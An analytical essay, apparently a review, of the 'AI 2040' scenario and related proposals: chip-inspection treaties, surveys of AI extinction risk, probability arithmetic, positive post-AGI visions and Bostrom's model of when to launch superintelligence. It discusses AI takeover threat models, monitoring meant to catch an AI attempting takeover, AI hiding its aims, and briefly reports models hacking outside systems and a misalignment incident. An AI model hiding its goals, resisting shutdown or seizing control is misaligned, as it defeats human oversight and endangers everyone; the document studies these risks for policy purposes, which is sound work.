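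AI 2040 describes a scenario, Plan S, in which research on advanced AI becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress becomes at least ten times slower. If superintelligence had been one year away, a tenfold slowdown would make it ten years away, arriving at about the same date as in Plan A. The reviewer doubts that even this would be possible without intrusive surveillance, because the line between legal and illegal research would be much less clear than for cloning.

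In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft of an agreement much like Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the cap, so a cluster too small to inspect could do little harm with the methods of 2025. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI. It would last until AI development could continue safely.

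Both plans depend on finding the chips, and both begin by stopping the training of more advanced models. They diverge when Plan A allows training to resume. Under Plan A, companies would then publish their research and build as many chips as the limits allow, while the MIRI researchers want dangerous research to stop and training to stay small. The two governments could therefore wait to choose between the plans until they had seen how well the inspections worked. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

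A commenter on the announcement proposes going further and destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that equip them. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate another one. An author replies that this may be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that 100,000 hidden chips could be decisive if there were no data centres, though they hardly matter when there are many. The commenter answers that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not start a secret project, and that the hidden chips would wear out.

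Others ask why AI 2040 gives so little space to making people more intelligent, which might be the best use of a long halt. The person who wrote its short Plan S scenario replies that other improvements would help as much, such as better public debate or monitoring that protects privacy. He suspects that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster, since many of those racing to build it now are very intelligent. He also thinks that raising everyone's intelligence substantially would take at least 40 years, because a generation would have to grow up before most people accepted the idea. The commenter who raised the question thinks alignment may be as far beyond present understanding as a Moon landing was for the ancient Greeks. For anyone who believes that, waiting 40 years is reasonable, while ten years of help from AIs that nobody fully trusts would be of little use.

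Nate Soares, of MIRI, calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to agree on wrong answers. At best, he hopes Plan A will produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

### Ideas are harder to inspect than chips

Some critics think Plan A does too little to restrain research on algorithms. One commenter fears that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which inspecting data centres would no longer matter. He wants governments to criminalise spreading such knowledge, as they do with some military technology, and to keep Chinese officials in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, at all times.

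One author replies that Plan A already includes significant measures to slow this research, and that banning discussion of it would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant points out that under the commenter's scheme both governments would learn about the dangerous method, and each could use it in secret. The commenter admits that this would still be very bad, and values the ban mainly for the delay.

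Plan A had hoped that publication would discourage research, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can use too. But researchers like to publish, and much of the field's progress has come from companies that gave their ideas away. When an interviewer raised this with Romeo Dean, he agreed that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulation.

Another commenter imagines how that regulation might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method. The American agency has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they are worried about an underwater data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, a safety test gives a worrying result. The agency takes another month to call the President, who is distracted by a war in the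 Middle East. The commenter guesses that such a system would slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and trusts governments much more to control factories and chips. Both this scenario and the one in which regulators get everything right are invented, but this one is closer to how most agencies work.

### Who would decide

In the scenario, the dispute of 2031 ends well because Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the scenario describes in detail how each country could wreck the other's economy but gives no procedure for settling disagreements before that happens. Governments usually sign agreements partly to avoid deciding everything by threats. A dangerous AI project might also be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts might disagree about the evidence. And a country might destroy the chips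 for reasons unrelated to any such project, for example if it depended on them less than its rival did.

One author replies that the group debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better design, and think openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each case as it came. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when hostile governments kept their staffs in constant contact. But those allies were fighting an enemy they both recognized, whereas the American and Chinese governments might disagree about whether there was any danger at all.

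China might not want the deal. Plan A argues that China would rather have an enforced tie than lose. But the critical review puts the American lead at only about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may not think they are losing. One Plan A author concedes that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but adds that it would give the United States more reason to. Another commenter points out that a deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening Xi's inner circle, which would make the decision. Davidson worries instead that Plan A would give China more chips and access to the best algorithms, making a single dictator more likely to win the race if the deal failed.

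The critical review also warns about surveillance. If businesses, campaigns and individuals all rely on AI, a government that can read what passes through the data centres can read almost everything. The scenario reserves computing power for services that keep no record of what users write, but it firmly guarantees only 100,000 H100-equivalents out of a total that reaches 100 billion. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the rules cover chips that cost around $40,000 each and leave phones and laptops alone. This addresses the fear that every computer would need a licence, but people would use those phones and laptops to talk to AI in the monitored data centres. One of the scenario's authors says that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse in a race. The first of these two replies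 is more useful because it means a legislature could demand stronger privacy without giving up the deal.

A reader of the announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks the plan takes the politics for granted. It requires American leaders, by 2028, to believe in superintelligence and to see it as inseparable from the rivalry with China. The reader asks why a government that believed this would leave AI in private hands. The government has emergency powers over industry, AI companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised to take them over would have a simpler message than one who promised a treaty. Nationalisation would presumably conflict with Plan A, which calls for many companies to have similar AI and treats a monopoly as one of the main dangers. That danger might lead a wise president to refuse, but an ordinary one might find a monopoly on AI attractive, so nationalisation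 is among the likelier ways for the plan to go wrong.

Mowshowitz responds to doubts about the politics by arguing that ideas can look hopeless until a crisis makes them popular, as happened in 2020 with lockdowns and trillions of dollars in emergency payments. Buterin, who is unsure whether superintelligence is near, suggests that both sides of the argument agree in advance on what would count as a crisis, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept this because they expect no such crisis. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many earlier warning signs.

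Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it invites China to match the rules. Chinese companies largely build on American advances, so slowing the American ones would slow both. He suggests starting with chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, and a rule that companies use perhaps 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Congress could pass all of these without China's agreement, and they would be useful even if the two countries never reached a deal.

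## How likely good and bad outcomes are judged to be

Five of *AI 2040*'s six authors expect companies to lose control of AI if they keep racing at nearly full speed, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. But in surveys, AI researchers typically put the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at around 5%, and most think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects have given even lower figures. These groups have often answered different questions, so their numbers alone are a poor guide to how much they disagree.

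### Adding up the routes

*AI 2040* puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. If anything short of total catastrophe counts as good, the chance of a good outcome by this route is between about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85).

This leaves out the 80–95% of cases in which governments do something else, so it is not the total chance of a good outcome. If one in ten of those cases went well, the total would be 14–25%. If half did, it would be 52–57%. Kokotajlo is a pessimist overall, though the figures for Plan A don't show this on their own. The Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL reports that he said on a podcast there is a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong, and notes that this is not a figure for extinction.

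Lifland has made estimates for the other routes, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists his figures for how likely each plan is to lead to a "great future" if the United States attempts it from early 2029. Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen, and the table uses the middle of their range.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of a great future if it does | Contribution to the total |
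|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: verified slowdown | 9% | 42% | 4% |
| B: sabotage China | 11.5% | 25% | 3% |
| C, with domestic regulation | 16.5% | 25% | 4% |
| C, without it | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| D: race | 37.5% | 10% | 4% |
| **All of these** | **89.5%** | | **18%** |

The remaining tenth covers everything else, including a complete halt. If those cases went as well as the others on average, the total chance of a great future would be about 20%. The same calculation gives about a 60% chance of an AI takeover. In the other 20% or so, people avoid a takeover but don't get a great future, perhaps because a dictator controls the AI.

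These totals combine one author's estimates with five authors' ranges. Nobody in the group has endorsed them, and Lifland is "very much not confident" in his precise figures. In the table, Plan D has the worst odds but contributes about as much to the chance of a great future as Plan A, because Plan D is about four times as likely to happen.

The 9% estimate for Plan A comes from a range of 3–15%, which is a little lower than the range 80,000 Hours gives. The looser phrase "something like it" may explain the difference. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already revised his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

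### Six authors, one scenario

The authors disagree widely about the risk of an AI takeover. Under Plan C, in which the leading company spends some of its lead on safety, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. If companies simply race, Kokotajlo puts it at 90% and Greenblatt at 45%.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover at between 7% and 75%, depending on how much political will there is to prevent it. A single overall estimate from him would therefore depend mostly on how much political will he expects.

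The group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of these began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says they went much better on average. Still, in roughly two of them, a new government stopped holding back AI development and misaligned AI took over. He also recalls a game in which the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

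Games in which a person plays the AI systems may be a fair guide to how people behave under pressure, but they provide almost no evidence about how likely misalignment is, because that player decides whether the systems are aligned.

### What AI researchers have said

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of AI that can do everything people can. Their median probabilities were 25% for a good outcome, 20% for an extremely good one, 10% for a bad one, and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. About one in nine respondents to that survey assigned zero probability to every neutral or bad outcome.

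The largest survey of this kind, conducted in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues working with the research group AI Impacts, reports the results. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

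Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few very worried people can raise the mean this far above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The mean therefore overstates how worried the typical researcher is, but reporting only the median hides the worried minority.

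These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Newer surveys and the forecasters

More recent surveys have used smaller or less representative groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% band. This is about ten times the researchers' median, but the difference doesn't measure the gap between the public and experts, because people who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The audience also chose from bands instead of writing down a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

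*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their knowledge of AI safety and their fears about AI. "P(doom)" means the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts tended to know the fewest AI safety concepts.

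This could mean that many researchers aren't worried because they haven't heard the arguments. It could also mean that people who find the arguments convincing then learn the vocabulary, while others lose interest. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to teach the ideas to a random group of researchers and see whether their estimates changed.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The following spring, the institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried people study and debate the risk from AI for weeks. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about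 20%, and the sceptics' was still about 0.1%.

The worried group and the sceptics didn't disagree just because one side hadn't heard the other's case. But when they considered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, their median estimates of the probability were closer, at about 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their apparent disagreement was about when things would go wrong and how badly.

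### Why the numbers differ so much

Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* shows only published estimates that Globaia could trace to a person's own words. Even accurately quoted estimates are hard to compare, because people differ in what they count as doom, how soon they expect it and what they assume about policy.

| Who | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16% |
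| Harvard audience, 2026 | Nearly the same | No limit | Mean 50.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.4% |
| Lifland | AI takeover, if companies race from 2029 | No limit | 75% |
| Kokotajlo | Things going horribly wrong | No limit | 70% |

Kokotajlo worries about dictatorship as well as AI takeover. The 2023 question was about the disempowerment of the whole human species, so a researcher answering it would probably not have counted a human dictator with obedient AI. Someone could therefore answer 5% and also expect AI to end democracy.

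Lifland's 75% is conditional on a race, while researchers who gave 5% in a survey may have assumed that governments would prevent one. Among other changes to the original question, the Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. This may have led people to imagine AI development without any restrictions, making their answers closer to forecasts of what happens by default.

Small changes in wording can affect answers even within one survey. When Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median answer was 10%, twice as high as for extinction caused by AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. The more specific question probably helped people imagine how extinction could happen. In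 a third version, adding "within the next 100 years" to the general question left the median at 5%. Either the researchers thought nearly all the danger would come in that time, or they didn't pay much attention to the time limit.

The period a risk estimate covers also affects how alarming it is. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year. Spread over five years, it is about 1% a year, far more than governments would knowingly accept from a nuclear power station.

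### Whether everything has to go right

A common argument for pessimism is that a good outcome requires many things to go right. Developers must align AI, governments must avoid a war over it, it must not be used to seize power, terrorists must not get a superweapon from it, people must keep some influence once machines do the work, and they must then choose a good future. If each of these six has an 85% chance of going right and they are independent, the chance that all six do is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. A bad outcome is then more likely than a good one, even though each requirement will probably be met.

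One reply is that the steps, like MacAskill and Moorhouse's five questions, may be correlated. Governments that can negotiate a treaty are also more likely to stop a coup and regulate laboratories. Suppose that each step has a 95% chance of going right in the three quarters of possible futures where the world is competent, and a 55% chance in the rest. The average for each step is still 85%, but the chance that all six go right rises from 38% to 56%.

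People can also correct mistakes. If they notice and repair half of all failures in time, each step effectively succeeds 92.5% of the time.

| Assumption | Chance that all six steps succeed |
|---|---:|
| Independent steps, no repairs | 38% |
| Correlated steps, no repairs | 56% |
| Independent steps, half of failures repaired | 63% |
| Correlated steps, half of failures repaired | 70% |

The replies can turn a pessimistic forecast into an optimistic one even if no single step becomes easier at the first attempt. But they only work if people can see failures and reverse them. Governments can repeal a bad tax on robots, for example, but Kokotajlo fears that an AI's faults could stay hidden, so that nobody could repair it. A fair calculation would give some steps a high chance of being fixed and others almost none.

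Multiplying many probabilities can also make a forecast overconfident. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten steps needed to reach AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It gives each step a probability of at least 16%, and the product is 0.4%. Each estimate was supposed to assume that all the earlier steps had succeeded. Once the right algorithms exist and are cheap to run, companies have very strong reasons to build the chips, so the later steps should often get very high probabilities. But people are reluctant to write down 98%, and if each of ten estimates is somewhat too low, their product will be far too low.

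The same method can make catastrophe look unlikely, because catastrophe also requires several steps. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when people are very unsure about each step.

For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen, each has a probability of either 90% or 10%, and nobody knows which. On average the risk is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But in seven of the eight possible combinations it is about 8% or less, and in the eighth it is 73%. Bates is right that we would probably be living in one of the seven safer worlds. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, because we might be living in the eighth.

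If a good outcome and a catastrophe both seem improbable because each requires many steps, then the outcome will probably be something in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse would accept this, because they expect most futures in which humanity survives to be mediocre. Anyone who thinks an in-between outcome is unlikely has to reject the many-steps argument against a good outcome, the one against catastrophe, or both.

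### Several ways to avoid disaster

Any one of several things may be enough to avoid catastrophe. Progress could stall, governments could ban dangerous systems, alignment could turn out to be easy, or monitoring could catch an AI that tried to take over. If these four safeguards fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 6% when each has a 50% chance of failing, and about 66% when each has a 90% chance.

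Correlation raises the risk in this case. If four protections each fail half the time, and fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 6%. If one cause, such as a frantic race, would defeat all four together, they are no better than one protection and the risk is 50%. An optimist can therefore appeal to correlation when everything has to go right, but not when one success would be enough.

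In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that people have a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and produces no surprising insights, though he doesn't think that chance is nearly good enough. He prefers a "playbook" to a plan, meaning a set of independent measures that each help a little if they partly succeed. His view is a useful correction to the idea that one mistake must ruin everything.

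*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a related argument for planning around several possible futures instead of describing one in detail. It praises the strategy of researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which is to build the ability to shut AI development down and then halt it. By its account, this strategy depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives and can succeed in more than one way. The strategy's chances still depend heavily on whether governments would agree to a halt, and each way of getting one may face much the same political obstacles.

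### What a good forecasting record is worth

Nobody has a track record of predicting the end of the world, so people often look at how well forecasters have predicted AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

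Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he also greatly underestimated progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September.

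These results are a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. They also weaken any low estimate of risk that assumed slow progress. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites an AI Impacts survey in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. Someone who believed that would have expected decades more safety research before then, and should probably be more worried now.

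People who have accurately predicted how fast AI would advance still disagree about whether it will end well. Company leaders came close on speed, and many of them expect AI to be wonderful. Kokotajlo, whose "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025 Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten, expects disaster. Both sides think AI will soon be extremely capable, but they disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it, and revenue and test scores can't resolve that disagreement.

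Forecasts of catastrophe are also almost impossible to score. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it, and a year without catastrophe does little to settle who is right. Suppose one person put the chance of catastrophe in 2026 at 1% and another put it at 5%. A year without catastrophe would make the first person's view only about 4% more credible relative to the second's. Even that is little evidence about later years, since most pessimists fear systems that companies haven't built yet.

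Smaller predictions can bear more directly on whether advanced AI will turn out well. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July that the Hugging Face incident was more egregious than any misalignment he had expected by then, but that the Trump administration had been more willing to restrain AI companies than he had expected. A year or two earlier, he would have said that alignment was going better than expected and government worse. He has now almost reversed both judgements, but he still doesn't think people will solve the problems in time.

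## Whether a good outcome needs deliberate policy

Lifland gives a great future a 10% chance if companies race and a 42% chance under a verified slowdown, so in his view a great deal depends on governments. Positive visions differ on how much governments have to do, and some hardly mention governments.

| Vision | Who holds power | What people do | What alignment must achieve | What governments must do | Is there a route? |
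|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gentle Singularity | AI users, within limits set by society | New kinds of work | A robust solution before superintelligence spreads | Set the limits, share the wealth | Two steps, few details |
| AI as normal technology | Existing institutions | Specify and supervise AI's work | Ordinary testing and limited permissions | Build resilience, spread AI | Slow adoption |
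| Machines of Loving Grace | A coalition of democracies | Mostly what they enjoy | Millions of reliable AI workers | Reform drug trials and, since 2026, regulate the pace | Added in 2026 |
| Deep Utopia | Not stated | Play, relationships, chosen goals | Assumed solved | Not stated | No |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | One AI acting on shared wishes | Whatever they would want | Almost everything, before the start | Not stated | No |
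| Paretotopia | Many rich parties | Pursue their own aims | AI that serves its owners | Draft agreements early, favour defence | In part |
| Nozick's framework | Communities under a common guard | Join, leave or found communities | A guard that nobody can misuse | Protect the right to leave | No |
| Cosmic bargain | AI systems | Live well on a fixed share | AI that keeps its word | Negotiate while people have leverage | No |
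| Tool AI | People and licensing authorities | Direct the tools | Little, if the limits hold | Cap computing power, agree a treaty | Yes |
| d/acc | Many separate groups | Defend themselves, later merge with AI | Some loyal AI systems | Fund defences, keep an emergency brake | In part |
| Viatopia | Nobody permanently | Reflect and choose | AI safe enough to advise them | Prevent dictatorship, keep options open | A list of first steps |
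| Plan A | Two governments, then aligned AI | Live mostly on a dividend | A solution found during a long pause | Track chips, limit AI's capabilities | Year by year |

Nearly all these visions need AI that reliably does what somebody wants. The cosmic bargain doesn't require the AI to share human aims, but people would still need to know that it would keep the deal. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to check this could probably build an aligned AI instead.

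The survey also traces much of the disagreement between visions to beliefs about how the world works. People who mainly fear terrorists using AI will accept more central control than people who mainly fear a dictator. Those who expect attack to be easier than defence may reluctantly want one dominant authority. And if a clever enough reasoner could discover moral truths, the case for letting a single system work them out, as Yudkowsky proposed, is stronger.

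### The missing transition

According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, most visions describe a stable arrangement and skip the dangerous years before it. In those years, AI would be taking over AI research, the tools for reaching agreements would be unfinished, and the distribution of power would be unsettled. An organiser quoted in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* likewise thinks there is "still basically no plan", and worries that the workshop gave the impression that experts were "calmly handling the situation".

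The complaint that positive visions leave out the transition applies most to the philosophers. Bostrom's solved world and Nozick's framework both start after the transition is over. Altman and Drexler describe parts of it. The complaint no longer applies to Amodei, who spent much of 2026 filling in this part, and it never applied to Aguirre or the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor have no separate transition to explain, because their vision is slow adoption itself.

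Most detailed plans for reaching a good outcome come from people who want to restrict AI, but even these plans start with political will already in place. Plan A starts with a president who already wants the deal, and Aguirre's plan starts with an American government willing to stop its own companies. Both explain in detail how to use that will but say much less about how to get it.

MacAskill lists useful actions more than he describes how to reach a good outcome. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes delaying events that could force civilisation onto one course, but says the most important next step for many of its ideas is further research. The survey suggests speeding up tools for forecasting, reasoning and negotiating, since nearly every vision needs them. This seems sensible, though a government could also use better forecasts to win a race.

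### The argument for deliberate policy

The case against leaving AI to drift goes roughly like this:

1. Competition rewards developers for speed more than for care.
2. Much of the harm from carelessness would fall on people outside the race.
3. Some mistakes would be impossible to undo.
4. No company or country can slow down enough alone at a cost it would accept.
5. So without rules that bind all the leading developers, they will take risks that most people wouldn't choose, and some of the damage may be permanent.

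Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model six months early, and that doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and an early release looks very profitable. If it waits, a competitor may take the $50 billion and create the same risk.

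Much of this also applies to fishing fleets, which can deplete fish stocks if nobody limits the catch. But the stocks often recover, so governments can try different limits until one works. If an AI disaster is permanent, governments have to get the rules roughly right beforehand.

Events in September 2026 gave the argument some support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the same week, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most of that value would go to shareholders, although everyone would share the risks. Against the argument, Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public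 until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime.

Without deliberate policy, the outcome could be bad even if no accident occurs. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence inherently concentrates power, because human labour loses its value and whoever can buy the most computing power gets the most intelligence. Ordinary competition would not obviously correct this.

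### What the opponents reject

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, in effect rejects the claim that careful companies lose out to their competitors. "Safety is how trust is earned", he said at the White House in September. This is true where customers can see failures. For example, an airline whose planes crash loses passengers. But customers can't see an AI's hidden aims, so a company might profit from a dangerous model until it causes a disaster.

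Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject the claim about permanent mistakes because they expect a resilient society to recover. Altman also relies on learning from what goes wrong. Buterin accepts that some mistakes could be fatal today but thinks better defences would make more of them survivable.

Extinction would kill AI developers too, so the harm would not fall only on outsiders. Developers therefore have a good reason to want the race to end, but one who expects somebody else to build the same system gains little by dropping out.

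How far a company can slow down alone depends partly on the size of its lead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is currently ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Amodei wants a law for much the same reason.

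### How steering could go wrong

Someone could accept the whole argument and still oppose a slowdown, because governments might make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. An early pause might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A ban with an exemption for national security could move research from civilian laboratories to military ones, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Research might also move to the countries least willing to cooperate. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be more explosive. Davidson has the same worry about Plan A.

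Planners can also lock in their own errors. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent, and compares ending it to getting into cold water, which a swimmer may keep putting off for another minute. The officials in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would lose little by waiting, and their successors could reason the same way. Under a strict global ban, nobody elsewhere could carry on and show that they were being too cautious. But the danger that a ban ends too soon is at least as real, since arms treaties have often lapsed while the threat they addressed remained.

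A global ban would also need inspectors and penalties, and Bostrom thinks enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. This is a serious objection to giving one authority control over all the chips. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because power may become concentrated without a ban too. Citizens can demand that several countries share the inspections and that courts review them, but they have less say over a company that reaches superintelligence first.

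### Bostrom's model of the cost of delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. His paper considers only the interests of people alive today.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that with it, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

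Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *p*, and safety research reduces it at a rate *r*. People die at a rate *m*₀ (1/40 a year) before the launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400 a year) after a successful one. Waiting a little longer removes risk at the rate *r* × *p*. In the meantime some people die who would have lived if the launch had gone well. The two effects balance when

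*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

People should wait if the risk is higher than this level and launch if it is lower. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below, and the launch points follow from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
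| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and people don't need to wait long if it is very fast. Other assumptions change the results without reversing them. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before, the wait of 8 months becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should launch sooner. Old, ill and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would also shorten the wait.

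In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up sharply once developers have the actual system to study, then slows as they run out of easier problems. The best policy is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with the pause lasting some months or a few years.

### What the model leaves out

The simple model overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a 2.5% chance of dying each year for people of every age, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. At that rate, and with risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. A starting risk of 20% would justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

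Average life expectancy is also a strange thing to maximise. Bostrom notes that *p* could stand for the expected share of people killed. By the same arithmetic, it would then be better to launch even if this were certain to kill 96% of humanity, as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years. He doesn't recommend this, and his later models allow for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, but the example is a good reason not to treat the 97% as an acceptable risk.

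*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future generations, which is its largest omission. People who care about them will accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile on such a view. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicts that people will quote its surgery comparison and slogan as general support for acceleration. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better one. This hasn't satisfied Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

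Developing AI quickly and then pausing may be harder than it sounds. The pause would come just when a finished system could bring its owner enormous wealth and power, and competitors might be only weeks behind. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Such an agreement would also be deliberate policy, and negotiators would probably have to prepare it years before the pause. Bostrom's paper is therefore a better argument against a long or early pause than against having a policy at all.

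### A slowed path could still be fast

Supporters of a slowdown reply that people would still get the benefits of AI in the meantime. In Plan A, superintelligence is delayed by ten years, but the economy still booms and AI matches top human experts by about 2035. The century of medical progress that Amodei envisions in a decade needs AI of roughly that level, not superintelligence.

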